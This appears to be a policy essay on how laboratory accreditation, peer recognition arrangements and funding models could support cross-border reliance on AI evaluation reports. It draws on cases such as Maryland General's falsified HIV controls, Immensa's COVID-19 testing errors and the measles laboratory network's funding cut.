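A government that wants to rely on a report from an institute it has never visited needs assurance about the institute's staff, methods and records as well as its proficiency scores, but it can rarely afford its own inspection. Accreditation provides this assurance for laboratories, and it works across borders because accreditation bodies in different countries agree to trust one another's inspections.

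### How a laboratory report becomes acceptable abroad

Suppose a factory in Singapore makes painted toys, and the market surveillance authority in Malta wants proof that the paint contains very little lead. A laboratory in Singapore can do the test, but it first has to organise its work to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories (medical laboratories, such as those that test children's blood for lead, follow ISO 15189 instead). The laboratory then asks Singapore's accreditation body, SAC, to assess it for that test. If the assessors find it competent, SAC adds the test to the laboratory's scope, the published list of tests it is accredited to do.

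The Maltese official may know nothing about SAC, so accreditation bodies also check one another. Experts from other countries assess SAC's procedures against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and join some of its visits to laboratories. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The laboratory can then put the arrangement's mark on its report, and the official can look up the scope of its accreditation online instead of travelling to Singapore.

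ILAC used to run these arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran them for bodies that certify products, people and management systems. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had replaced both on 1 January 2026, with a single recognition arrangement. Regional groups in Africa, Europe and elsewhere still support the peer evaluations. Accreditations from before the merger remain valid, and laboratories can keep using the old marks during the transition, so a genuine report may carry either the old mark or the new one. SAC has become a full member and keeps the recognition it had before.

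A regulator has to accept a foreign report only if its own law or policy requires it, because accreditation bodies, not governments, sign the arrangement. The summary given by UKAS, the British accreditation body, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", is therefore a little optimistic. In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 obliges national authorities to accept reports from laboratories accredited by any European body that has passed peer evaluation.

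The same regulation lets a member state use another member's accreditation body if it can't sensibly run its own, which helps small states. In southern Africa, more than a dozen countries share one accreditation body, SADCAS, based in Botswana. A country therefore doesn't need its own laboratory or accreditation body to have a result it can check.

### What assessors check

Assessors can look at only a small part of a laboratory's work, so they often pick a finished report and trace it backwards. They ask who ran the test, who trained that person, when the instrument was last calibrated, and what the control samples showed. At an AI testing institute, they could pick one score and ask for the model version, the settings file, the scoring program and the saved answers. If the staff can't find these within a few hours, they probably couldn't investigate a complaint either.

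The assessors also ask for evidence that the method works. The laboratory has to show that it can accurately measure lead in the toy paint and state how uncertain the result is. It doesn't have to show that lead is the right thing to measure. If the real danger is a small wheel that a child could swallow, an accurate lead report won't identify it, even though neither the laboratory nor its assessors have made a mistake.

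Kalkar and colleagues likewise point out that an evaluator of AI may properly apply a method that can't support the conclusion. An institute with excellent records could satisfy an assessor while using the faulty Icelandic HellaSwag test.

Forensic scientists deal with this by reviewing methods separately from laboratories. In a "scientific foundation review", they collect the evidence for a whole technique and describe what it can establish and under what conditions. Kalkar and colleagues want independent institutions to do this for AI evaluations. A review of the textbook test would need to check whether separate panels of teachers agree on which errors are misleading, and whether the number of errors in the test matches what teachers later find in their classrooms. One review could serve every pool member that used the method, though each would have to repeat the part about its own language.

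### Unreliable HIV results at an accredited hospital

Inspectors can also miss faults that accreditation is supposed to catch. Between June 2002 and August 2003, Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore tested patients for HIV and hepatitis on a faulty analyser. Laboratories normally run control samples with known contents alongside patients' samples, and hold back the results if the controls come out wrong. At Maryland General, staff edited the control readings to fall within the acceptable range and released the patients' results (Paxton 2005, *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember*). They also ignored follow-up tests that contradicted their results.

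Cummings (2004), the hospital's local representative, told Congress in *Introduction of the Clinical Laboratory Compliance Improvement Act of 2004* that more than 450 results were questionable. State officials thought the problem might be larger, and their report found that nearly 2,200 patients could have received incorrect results, according to The Advocate's *Maryland hospital's HIV, hepatitis C testing problems worse than previously reported* (2004). Retesting later confirmed the great majority of the results, though the laboratory had no good reason to trust them when it reported them to patients.

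The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories as well as organising proficiency tests, inspected the hospital in April 2003, in the middle of this period. It found minor deficiencies and awarded its standard certificate, "Accredited with Distinction". State inspectors had visited the previous November and found serious problems in management and quality assurance, but they did not detect the faulty testing. It became known only after a former employee, Kristin Turner, complained about the HIV and hepatitis testing in December 2003. By then the hospital had stopped using the analyser.

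Each inspecting body had seen part of the problem. In *Laboratory Operations at Maryland General Hospital*, Tunis (2004) testified for CMS, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, that every inspection since 2002 had found similar management weaknesses, but no inspecting body had told all the others. The college learned about the HIV results from the newspapers. It then made its own visit, found the same faults and suspended two departments' accreditation for 30 days.

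Paxton's article appeared in the college's own magazine, and the experts it quotes tend to defend inspection. One argues that nobody can expect a typical inspection to uncover this kind of conduct, and that the staff who run the tests are the real safeguard. This is probably right about falsified records, but staff at Maryland General had complained to their superiors and, according to Cummings, faced intimidation for it. The college's senior official for accreditation blamed cost-cutting and an administrator who had taken control from the laboratory's medical director.

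### How American inspectors missed problems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, then examined the whole system. Its report *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) covers about 36,000 laboratories that had to be inspected every two years by a government agency or one of six private accreditors.

Most laboratories knew when the inspectors were coming. State agencies could give up to two weeks' notice, the College of American Pathologists gave seven weeks on average, and COLA, which mainly accredits laboratories in doctors' surgeries, gave twelve. Officials in two states said their inspectors had found records of periodic quality-control checks all completed in the same handwriting and the same coloured ink. One of the college's inspectors described a pathologist who had tidied and signed about three months of records the night before a visit.

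The college relied mainly on volunteers from other laboratories, who each inspected about one laboratory a year, while full-time inspectors at other organisations each inspected between 30 and 200. Two-thirds of the volunteers who had recently taken part in an inspection had received no formal training in the previous three to five years. Standards also varied between states. In 2004, inspectors in six states recorded no serious deficiencies, while those in South Carolina recorded them at about a quarter of laboratories. Some state officials admitted that their inspectors preferred to teach laboratories the rules rather than record serious deficiencies.

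Between 1998 and 2004, CMS proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories but imposed them on only 501. Most of the others had corrected the fault during a grace period, which is reasonable the first time. But 274 laboratories had the same serious fault at consecutive inspections, and only 30 of those received a sanction.

CMS promised to act on 11 of GAO's 13 recommendations but believed that laboratories had improved since the early 1990s. Tunis had told Congress that early inspections under the 1988 law found quality problems at up to 35% of laboratories, compared with less than 7% by 2004. COLA objected that GAO had left out data showing a decline in serious deficiencies at laboratories it had inspected over several years, according to CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality*. These declines may reflect better laboratories, more lenient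 inspectors or both. Proficiency tests don't depend on an inspector's judgement, and the share of laboratories accredited by the college that failed them rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

Some of the remedies cost little. In October 2004 the college began requiring laboratories to display a poster explaining how to complain, and complaints doubled from about 11 to 22 a month. In 2006 it and another large accreditor switched to unannounced inspections at most hospital laboratories. A pool for AI testing could copy both practices by giving institute staff a confidential contact outside the institute, and by choosing a finished evaluation at random and asking for the saved records the same day. The members should also agree to warn one another about serious faults, since at Maryland General even the official inspectors failed to do so.

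### Immensa's missing accreditation

In 2021, British officials relied on an accreditation that a laboratory did not have. Immensa, a private company, ran a laboratory in Wolverhampton that processed COVID-19 tests for the government's testing service, NHS Test and Trace. In a PCR test, staff set a threshold that separates a positive signal from a negative one. From 2 September to 12 October, Immensa's threshold was wrong, and the laboratory told thousands of infected people that they didn't have the virus.

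The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which had taken over the testing service, first estimated that there were about 43,000 incorrect negative results. Its analysts later lowered the figure to about 39,000. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of incorrect negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2022) compared the worst-affected areas of south-west England with similar areas that had sent few samples to Wolverhampton. It estimated that the error led to about 55,000 additional infections, 680 hospital admissions and just over 20 deaths. The last two figures are very uncertain, with plausible ranges from 574 fewer admissions to 1,830 more, and from 25 fewer deaths to 154 more. But so many extra infections would almost certainly have put some people in hospital.

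A government spokesperson at first described the Immensa laboratory as fully accredited, according to Full Fact's *Government hasn’t explained differing statements on lab accused of inaccurate Covid-19 results*. UKAS replied that it had accredited neither Immensa nor its sister company, Dante Labs.

According to the official inquiry, UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, Immensa applied to UKAS on 30 December 2020, but only for tests that it sold privately, for example to travellers. The application originally covered a PerkinElmer machine. Immensa added a Nonacus machine in July 2021 and withdrew the PerkinElmer machine from the application in August. The UKAS team made a conditional recommendation for the Nonacus machine on 17 September, but never reached a final decision. The threshold error happened on the PerkinElmer machine, in work for the government,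 so even a successful application would not have covered the tests that went wrong.

Both of Immensa's government contracts required accreditation, but officials had decided not to apply those clauses. At first they had a fair reason, because UKAS had stopped visiting laboratories early in the pandemic and accreditation for a new test took months. For the second contract, officials instead asked bidders whether they were willing to become accredited and rejected anyone who answered no. They had no formal process for following up on the answers.

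NHS Test and Trace also had its own check, a form with 34 criteria that its scientists completed mostly from documents the laboratory supplied. The Wolverhampton laboratory began work under the first contract in January 2021 without a completed form. Officials had also wrongly recorded that Dante's laboratory in Italy was accredited there. When the inquiry asked the Italian accreditation body, it learned that the laboratory was only registered, which anyone could have found out earlier by asking.

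It is less clear that accreditation would have prevented the error. The inquiry could not identify any single gap that, if closed, would have done so, and staff can still set a threshold wrongly after an assessment. Comparing results with other laboratories would have been better protection. During those six weeks, Immensa reported 2.4% of samples as positive, and the rest of the network 11.3%. In 1,000 samples, a typical laboratory would have found about 113 positives, and chance would seldom have changed that number by more than 20. At Immensa's rate, it would have found 24. Immensa's samples came from a somewhat different mix of people, but the difference in rates was far too large for that to explain. The inquiry concluded that information already available at the time could have revealed the problem sooner.

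### A step-by-step route for poorer laboratories

Britain introduced a three-stage route to accreditation in January 2021, but only for laboratories that sold COVID-19 tests privately. African health ministries had needed a staged route years earlier, because very few of their laboratories could meet ISO 15189, and those that made good progress but fell short received no recognition for it. In 2009 the World Health Organization's African office, the CDC and other partners launched a staged approach in Kigali. Its two parts are SLIPTA, a system for rating laboratories, and SLMTA, a training programme for their managers.

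Under SLIPTA, auditors score a laboratory on a checklist based on ISO 15189. A score of 55% earns one star, and each further ten points adds another, up to five stars at 95%. A laboratory with four or five stars is in a good position to apply for accreditation. The stars are not accreditation, and the international recognition arrangement doesn't cover them.

SLMTA teaches managers how to raise the score. They attend three workshops over a year or more. After each one, they carry out improvement projects in their own laboratories, such as preventing reagent shortages or shortening the wait for results, and experienced staff visit to help. Audits at the beginning and end measure the change. The audits mostly show how well a laboratory is run rather than whether its results are correct.

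A pool could use a similar ladder for AI testing bodies. A university group in a small country might earn the first step by keeping complete records and getting a similar result when it repeats its own test. It could earn the next by marking saved answers accurately in a proficiency round, and a later one by designing and validating its own test. Other members would then know which work they could already entrust to the group. After the Immensa inquiry, UKHSA's investigators recommended a similar arrangement for emergencies, with published stages towards accreditation, clear expectations at each stage and an overall time limit.

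### A recognition scheme with unequal members

Common Criteria is an international standard for describing and testing the security of computer products such as smart cards and firewalls. About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which they can join without testing products themselves. Some, such as Singapore and Norway, run national schemes in which approved laboratories test products and a certification body checks the work and issues a certificate. Others, such as Denmark and Ethiopia, have joined only to accept certificates. All members have seats on the arrangement's management committee.

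A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other issuing countries follow its evaluations, and must accept further checks later. Britain, one of the founders, closed its own scheme in 2019 and now accepts other members' certificates without issuing any. A small state that does the same therefore doesn't look backward or poor.

Since 2014, the members have had to recognise only fairly basic evaluations and those that follow requirements they developed together. A country can also refuse a certificate for reasons of national security. These limits make the arrangement less useful for the most sensitive products, but they have helped to keep together governments that don't fully trust one another.

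A certificate is also only as useful as the requirements behind it. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at a fairly high level in 2002. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the requirements assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions, so the certificate had little value for anyone who connected the computer to the internet. A buyer who saw only the level could easily have missed this.

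A certificate applies to one version of a product. After a minor change, the maker can describe it and ask the certification body to extend the certificate without a full new evaluation. This works reasonably well for ordinary software, where an engineer can see which lines of code have changed. It would work less well for AI, because even the developer can't predict from a description of new training how every answer will change. An AI pool could allow such extensions for changes to a menu or a login page, but it should retest after any change to the model or its instructions.

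The split between issuing and accepting members would suit AI testing. Two or three institutes could issue findings on dangerous capabilities, and the other members could accept them and vote on what to test next. The roles could be reversed for tests in a particular language. Iceland, for example, could issue findings from tests in Icelandic, and larger members could accept them.

### What an AI certificate covers in 2026

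A supplier may already be able to show a ministry an AI certificate with an accreditation mark, often for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. To earn it, a company has to show that it has suitable policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies and issue these certificates. Neither standard requires anyone to measure how many mistakes a product makes, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still sell a translation system that is poor at Icelandic.

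In January 2025 Dubai announced an "AI Seal" for firms that sell AI services, with six grades based largely on a firm's activity and contribution to the local economy. Government bodies were to sign contracts only with firms that had the seal. It may protect a buyer from a company with no staff or experience, but it does not replace a test of the product.

Standards for testing AI systems themselves exist mainly for narrow tasks. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list standard methods for measuring how accurately a program classifies items and how well image recognition withstands interference. India's telecommunications standards body has a procedure for rating the fairness of AI systems. An accreditation body could assess a laboratory for tests like these much as it assesses laboratories that test paint for lead. But Agarwal and Nene also found that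 important parts of AI governance, such as incident reporting, lack standard assessment procedures and certification.

An institute would have to write its own method for testing a textbook translator or a tutoring program. ISO/IEC 17025 allows this if the laboratory can show that the method suits its purpose. The difficulty is finding assessors who know enough about both language models and school science to judge the evidence.

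American states have begun to approve evaluators by law, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. California's SB 813 requires organisations seeking designation as independent verification organisations to convince the state's Government Operations Agency of their expertise, independence and methods. The law sets 2028 as the date for obtaining this designation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but registration alone is not evidence of competence. Connecticut's consumer protection department will choose the evaluators for that state's pilot. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued, so companies will have a reason to seek a lenient evaluator.

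Illinois, the only one of the three to make audits compulsory, requires auditors to be "competent" and financially independent of the developers. The law doesn't specify who decides whether an auditor is competent. A bill that Ohio has not passed would let the state withdraw a licence if an evaluator's methods become obsolete, a sensible rule in a field that changes so quickly.

All these approvals are designations, which a foreign government should not mistake for accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. A state agency can check an evaluator's qualifications and ask to see its written procedures, but it has no agreed standard for judging whether the methods work. Kalkar and colleagues also mention no arrangement for one state to recognise another's evaluators, or for a foreign ministry, such as one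 in Malta, to do so.

They suggest that an agency start by checking what it can already assess, namely technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management. Each designation should cover a defined kind of work, so that an evaluator designated for classroom tutors can't automatically test systems for cyberattacks. The agency should also review some finished evaluations, chosen partly at random, and make the evaluator repeat the analysis at its own expense if the evidence doesn't support the conclusions. This resembles laboratory accreditation and would be a good basis for mutual recognition later. Until then, anyone who wants to rely on a foreign AI report has to do some of the checks that an accreditation body would otherwise do.

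### Checks before relying on a foreign report

One or two officials can make most of these checks in a few days, provided that the institute answers their questions.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The test matches the local decision | Sample tasks, the definition of an error and the kind of user the test represents | A general benchmark score, or a test set translated by machine |
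| The system is the one on offer | Version, settings, connected tools and date of the test | The report gives only a brand name |
| Any accreditation covers this test | The scope on the accreditation body's own website, with the method and the site | The supplier has "applied", is "registered" or has a certificate for its management system |
| The accreditation body has passed peer evaluation | Its entry in the international recognition arrangement | A body that nobody outside the industry has checked |
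| The method is valid for the question | Evidence that results in the test match results in use | No such evidence, and no admission that it is missing |
| The testers make few mistakes | A recent proficiency result in the same language and type of test | Only a judge model has marked the answers |
| The report is complete | A list of what the evaluator could not see or publish | Redactions with no statement on whether they affect the conclusion |
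| The evaluator had no stake in the result | The names of those who paid for and commissioned the test | The supplier chose the evaluator and could stop publication |
| The result is plausible | Results from other institutes for the same or similar systems | A large difference that nobody has explained |
| Somebody will report later problems | A promise to notify users of corrections, withdrawals and new versions | No contact person and no expiry date |

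A ministry that insisted on every check would have almost no AI reports to use in 2026. The first two checks are essential, because a test of the wrong thing or the wrong version can't support the decision, however well the institute performed it. A missing accreditation matters much less if the institute supplies its records and a second team has reached a similar result. Officials should also accept a report that finds the evidence insufficient. If they treat it as a failure by the evaluator, the next evaluator will be tempted to give a firmer answer than the evidence allows.

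Suppose a Danish institute reports that a system makes misleading errors in 2% of science passages it translates from English into Danish, and Iceland's education ministry wants to use the finding. The institute has no accreditation for the test, since nobody offers it, but it has published its method and shares all the saved translations. If Icelandic schools would use the same version of the system with the same settings, the ministry can reasonably accept the findings on formulas, units and missing paragraphs. It can't accept the 2% error rate, because the system may be much worse at translating into Icelandic.

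The ministry can still reuse the method. It could ask two Icelandic teachers to mark 200 translated passages using the Danish definitions, and send a random 20 of them to a third teacher who hasn't seen the first marks. If the teachers disagree about many of the 20, the definitions need more work before anyone relies on the error rate.

A test report has no legal force in another jurisdiction either. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no power to act on its own findings. If a foreign institute finds that a product breaks the law, the local authority still has to open a case, give the supplier a chance to respond and decide on a remedy. The authority should ask early whether the institute would let it use the test records as evidence, and whether one of the testers would be willing to explain them in court.

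## Who pays for shared testing

If a Danish institute lets Iceland reuse its method and spends a week answering Iceland's questions about it, Danish taxpayers pay for part of Iceland's test. Denmark might do that once as a favour. A pool that retests products every year needs reliable funding, and the source of that funding affects who can order a test and which products the testers examine.

### Five sources of money

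| Source | Continuity | Access for poor members | Choice of what to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation in one country | Good until that government changes its priorities | Free, if the government lets outsiders use the service | The government that pays |
| A single donor | Good until the donor leaves, then very poor | Free | The donor, at least in outline |
| Subscriptions from members | Good if no member pays too large a share | Depends on whether subscriptions rise with national income | The members, by vote |
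| A fee for each test | Poor, because income falls whenever orders do | Worst, since poor members can order little | Whoever orders the test |
| A compulsory levy on industry | Good while the law stands | Free | Whoever runs the fund |

A pool can combine several of these. Salaries, secure computers and the upkeep of test sets cost about the same whether the pool runs five tests a year or fifty. Fees are a bad way to cover such costs, because one year with few orders may force the pool to let its specialists go. They are better suited to the extra cost of a particular test, such as teachers' time marking translations. Even then, a modest fee can stop a poor member from checking a product that only its own schools use, and no other member has a reason to pay for that test. The American coalition that planned a network of health AI laboratories never settled whether hospitals or developers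 should pay.

Some donors can withdraw their support more easily than others. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the period it covers, but they count free credits for a company's AI service as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

Poor members also face exchange-rate risk, since AI companies usually charge in dollars. Adan and colleagues cite research in which speakers of languages with few digital resources paid more for the same amount of useful output, and currency swings made the problem worse. A pool could set each subscription in the member's own currency and share the risk among its members.

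### The measles network after the American cut

The measles laboratory network depended heavily on one donor, the CDC, which had funded it since it began about 25 years earlier, according to Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'*. WHO put the cost at $8 million a year. Swissinfo's *WHO's global lab network faces collapse without new funding* reports that the network had 760 laboratories and tested about 500,000 samples a year. The cost was therefore roughly $10,500 per laboratory, or $16 per sample.

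No one can run a laboratory on $10,500 a year. A WHO spokesperson said the budget was low because some laboratories in rich countries provide their own staff and infrastructure. The American money presumably went mostly to poorer laboratories and to things such as coordination and training, which no country has much reason to buy for the others.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The order also ended the network's American funding, according to CSIS's *A Quarter-Century of Disease Prevention Efforts at Risk*. The CDC told reporters that it still paid for its own measles laboratories but no longer supported those in other countries. By March, WHO's director-general was warning that the network faced "imminent shutdown".

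The United States had selfish reasons to keep paying. A vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University told Michigan Public that measles no longer circulated permanently in the country, so its outbreaks began with infections from abroad. A Turkish professor said his country used the network to follow measles in Syria and Iraq. But a country gets the network's warnings whether or not it contributes, so each government could wait for another to replace the American money.

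Private donors covered part of the gap. On 29 May 2025 the WHO Foundation (2025), an independent body that raises private money for WHO's work, launched an emergency appeal for $3.6 million. The money was meant to maintain the network's global functions and support 20 priority laboratories and the measles response in 22 high-risk African countries. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation offered to match donations up to $2 million. The WHO Foundation's *Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network* reports that the appeal raised $2 million, half of it from ELMA and the rest from the Skoll Foundation, Delta Philanthropies and others. The total was a little over half the target and a quarter of what the United States had given each year.

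The WHO Foundation says the money kept testing, sample transport and emergency coordination going without interruption, but as a fundraiser it has an interest in telling donors that their gifts worked. In *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks*, the proceedings of an August 2025 meeting of African laboratory leaders, several countries report delays in buying reagents, interrupted equipment servicing and difficulty transporting samples. These problems followed wider cuts in American and European aid, so the measles cut alone may not explain them. A survey of 30 African countries, discussed at the same meeting, found that more than half relied on donors for core laboratory work. Half could not have kept services going for more than three months without outside support.

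### How large the network is and what it costs

Sources give different figures for the network's size, partly because they count different things. Michigan Public reports laboratories in over 150 countries, one WHO Foundation article reports them in 164, and the foundation's appeal reports them in 190. The figure of 190 probably includes countries that have no laboratory and rely on one abroad.

The disagreement about money is harder to resolve. Swissinfo says the network relied entirely on the $8 million from the United States, but the WHO Foundation calls the CDC only one of its largest funders. The foundation's appeal put the yearly need at $22 million for the network and WHO's global measles and rubella programme together, while its later page gives that figure as the budget of the network alone. The appeal's description is more plausible, because Swissinfo reports that the United States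 also gave $5 million a year for measles specialists in Geneva, regional offices and affected countries. If so, American money had covered $13 million of the $22 million, or about 60%.

The network has survived, but its finances were still uncertain in 2026. In *Measles and Rubella*, the WHO Foundation was still asking the public that year to donate to the laboratories, and it put the price of equipping a national laboratory for genetic testing at $50,000. A midterm review, summarised in the Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Midterm Report Reinforces Need*, found that systems for tracking the disease were under financial strain. It is unclear how much of the missing American money has been permanently replaced by governments and other donors.

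Measles deaths did not rise in the year of the cut. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, the fewest ever. This doesn't show that the cut was harmless, because deaths depend mainly on vaccination, the emergency money kept some laboratories going, and weaker testing can hide cases. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status in November 2026, but the cut is not to blame. Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026) attributes the spread in the region to large outbreaks among unvaccinated people in North America.

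Measles testing is about as easy to raise money for as any cause. It protects children, it is cheap, and WHO estimates that each dollar spent on preventing measles returns $58. The appeal still fell well short of its target, so an AI pool that tests school software in languages with few speakers would probably raise much less.

### The closure of two reference laboratories at the CDC

In 2025, American state laboratories also lost services that the federal government had provided. In early April, the US health department laid off the staff of two CDC laboratories, one for viral hepatitis and one for sexually transmitted infections. The laboratories tested for rare forms of hepatitis and for drug-resistant infections, as Steenhuysen reported for Reuters. The head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which represents the state laboratories, said the country no longer had these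 services.

The hepatitis laboratory was investigating an outbreak in Florida when the CDC told state and local health departments that it would accept no more hepatitis specimens. The laboratory's scientists had identified nine infected patients, according to The Washington Post, and had begun to receive blood from others. Comparing the strains could have shown which patients belonged to the same chain of infection.

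States that did their own testing were affected too. Many relied on the CDC for supplies to check the accuracy of their tests, as an official told CBS News, and for detailed guidance on methods. A state laboratory could keep testing without these supplies for a while, but it would have a harder time noticing when its results were wrong.

On 3 April the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told reporters that the department would have to reverse about a fifth of its cuts "because we'll make mistakes" (NPR, 2025). The next day the laboratories' association wrote to him to ask for the staff of both laboratories back. On 11 June the department revoked more than 400 layoffs at the CDC. This might restore the hepatitis laboratory's entire staff, according to *More than 400 CDC staff may be called back to work* (Eisner, 2025). The reinstated staff also included people from the laboratory for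 sexually transmitted infections, according to CIDRAP's *CDC reinstates hundreds of workers*. A CDC newsletter published before a meeting in September 2025 describes that laboratory as ready to help states with outbreaks.

The CDC changed its list of tests again from 30 March 2026. MLO's *CDC test directory updates* (2026) reports that it added two, for hantaviruses and for drug resistance in *Brucella* bacteria, and permanently dropped two blood tests for parasites. It also paused many others, including tests for adenoviruses and poxviruses. EMS1 reported that the CDC had paused more than two dozen types of test, and the head of the laboratories' association said it had never paused so many kinds. The government called the pause a temporary result of a routine quality review. The CDC pointed out that commercial laboratories offered alternatives to some of the tests. CIDRAP's *State public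 health labs step up as CDC pauses testing* describes how state laboratories took over part of the work, including tests for rabies and mpox.

A quality review can be a good reason to pause a test, as the faulty COVID-19 kits of 2020 showed. But users need advance notice of a pause, whatever the reason. American states have senators and representatives who can complain on their behalf. If Iceland came to rely on free tests from the British AI institute, it would have no such representatives in Britain, which would be paying for the tests.

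A small jurisdiction in that position should ask for a written agreement, even if the service is free. The institute could promise six months' notice before it stops a type of test and enough time to finish any tests under way. It should also leave copies of the questions, scoring programs and saved answers with a second institute. A pool can store such backups far more cheaply than a laboratory network, which has to keep its reference samples in freezers.

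### What AI testing costs

National AI institutes started with very different sums. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about 10 million a year. These founding sums indicate scale but may not match the institutes' current budgets.

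The cost of the work itself varies even more. Sunbird AI used 20 hours of processor time, the EU's pilot facility cost €1.5 million, and one American hospital spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a few models.

Local testing can be cheap, as a rough budget for the Icelandic textbook test shows. If two teachers each marked 200 translated passages at 15 minutes per passage, they would need 100 hours in total. A third teacher would spend five hours on a random 20 of the passages, and a test designer and a statistician would work 80 hours between them. At €60 an hour, the 185 hours would cost about €11,000. Having one teacher then mark 40 passages a month would add 120 hours, or €7,200, over a year. The computing cost would be small in comparison.

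Nearly half the cost of the first test is for design and statistics, and the members of a pool could share much of that. They could not share the cost of the teachers' hours in the same way, because every language needs its own markers. A pool therefore saves its members less on tests of local fitness than on tests for dangerous capabilities, where they can all use one team's findings. If a pool employed 25 specialists for such a team at €120,000 each, including taxes and pensions, it would spend €3 million a year before buying any computing power.

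### A pool with one large member

Suppose ten governments set up a pool with fixed costs of €6 million a year. They agree to split 30% of this equally and 70% in proportion to national income. One member has 70% of the group's combined income, and the other nine have equal shares of the rest.

The equal part is €1.8 million, so each member pays €0.18 million. The part based on income is €4.2 million. The large member pays 70% of that, or €2.94 million, which brings its total to €3.12 million. Each of the others has about 3.3% of the joint income and pays €0.14 million, for a total of €0.32 million.

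This formula is fair and a good deal for the small members, but the large member now provides 52% of the budget. If it leaves and costs stay the same, each of the remaining nine has to pay €0.67 million, slightly more than twice as much as it does now, and some may not be able to afford that. If two of them leave as well, the other seven have to pay €0.86 million each.

Capping the share that any one member may pay would make the large member's departure much easier for the others to absorb, but it would not reduce what they pay afterwards. With a cap of 25%, the large member would pay €1.5 million and each of the others €0.5 million. If the large member left, the others' payments would rise by a third to €0.67 million each, the same as without a cap. The increase is smaller only because each of them would already have been paying €0.18 million more every year.

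The nine could each put that €0.18 million into a reserve instead. They would save €1.62 million a year, so after two years they would have €3.24 million, enough to replace the large member's contribution for one year.

| Arrangement | Large member pays | Each small member pays | Each small member pays after the large one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | €3.12 million | €0.32 million | €0.67 million at once |
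| Cap of 25% on any member's share | €1.5 million | €0.5 million | €0.67 million at once |
| Formula, with savings by the small members | €3.12 million | €0.5 million, of which €0.18 million goes into the reserve | After two years of saving: €0.32 million for one year, then €0.67 million |

The reserve is better value than the cap as protection against a sudden loss of money. But a cap also limits the power of any one member, because a member paying a quarter of the budget is less able to threaten the rest than one paying half. The members might reasonably choose a cap of about 40% and a smaller reserve. They also have to keep the reserve for emergencies, although finance ministries dislike unused money and somebody will suggest spending it whenever the pool has a bad year.

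With a two-year notice period, the large member would pay another €6.24 million before leaving, and the others could plan two budgets around its departure. But the pool can hardly sue a government that stops paying. Collecting each subscription a year in advance would be safer, because a member that leaves without notice would already have paid for the following year.

The pool must still eventually find a new large member, charge the others more or do less. If the nine small members could afford at most €0.45 million each, the budget would fall to about €4 million, and the pool would have to cut its costs by a third. It should decide in advance which work to stop first. The WHO Foundation had to choose under pressure in 2025, when it concentrated on the 20 priority laboratories.

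Members could also contribute partly in work, as rich countries do in the measles network by running their own laboratories. Iceland might supply trained markers and Icelandic test sets in place of some of its subscription. This helps a government that has skilled people but little spare cash. Members should agree on a price for such work beforehand, and the pool still needs cash to pay its specialists.

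### A levy on developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring the developers of the most advanced AI models to pay into a common fund. Companies that build or use products based on those models would join later. The researchers want to avoid what happened with credit rating agencies, which depended on fees from the banks whose products they rated. The economic argument for charging companies is that they profit from their products and know the most about the risks, but may spend too little on investigating those risks.

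A fund administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. The administrator would belong to the body that decides who qualifies as an evaluator, but would have its own governing board, with no seats for companies or evaluators. A public authority would approve the budget and the fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year. Fees would depend on the expected work, such as how many model families a company has, how often they change and how complex the tests are. Smaller companies would pay less.

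Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the prices of the rest. A company could object that the chosen evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. The evaluator would be paid in stages as it completed the work, and its pay would not depend on how many faults it found.

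The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts. The first would pay for ordinary testing, the largest job. The second, a protected reserve, would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The third would support new evaluators, shared methods and proficiency testing, which currently has no regular funding in AI. The other two would cover public reports and administration. Kalkar and colleagues also want the law to settle in advance what happens to unused money and how the fund would handle insolvency. A subscription pool would face the same questions.

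The plan has two main precedents, both in the United States. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the work of firms that audit listed companies. Laws of 2002 and 2010 require listed companies and securities dealers to fund the board, which can take legal action against any that refuse. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of new medicines.

Both arrangements have lasted for decades, which is encouraging, but their levies pay for somebody to check evidence that the company has produced or bought. Listed companies still hire their own auditors, and drug companies still organise their own clinical trials. The proposed AI fund would pay for the evidence itself, so it would need more money and would have to make many more decisions about who does the testing.

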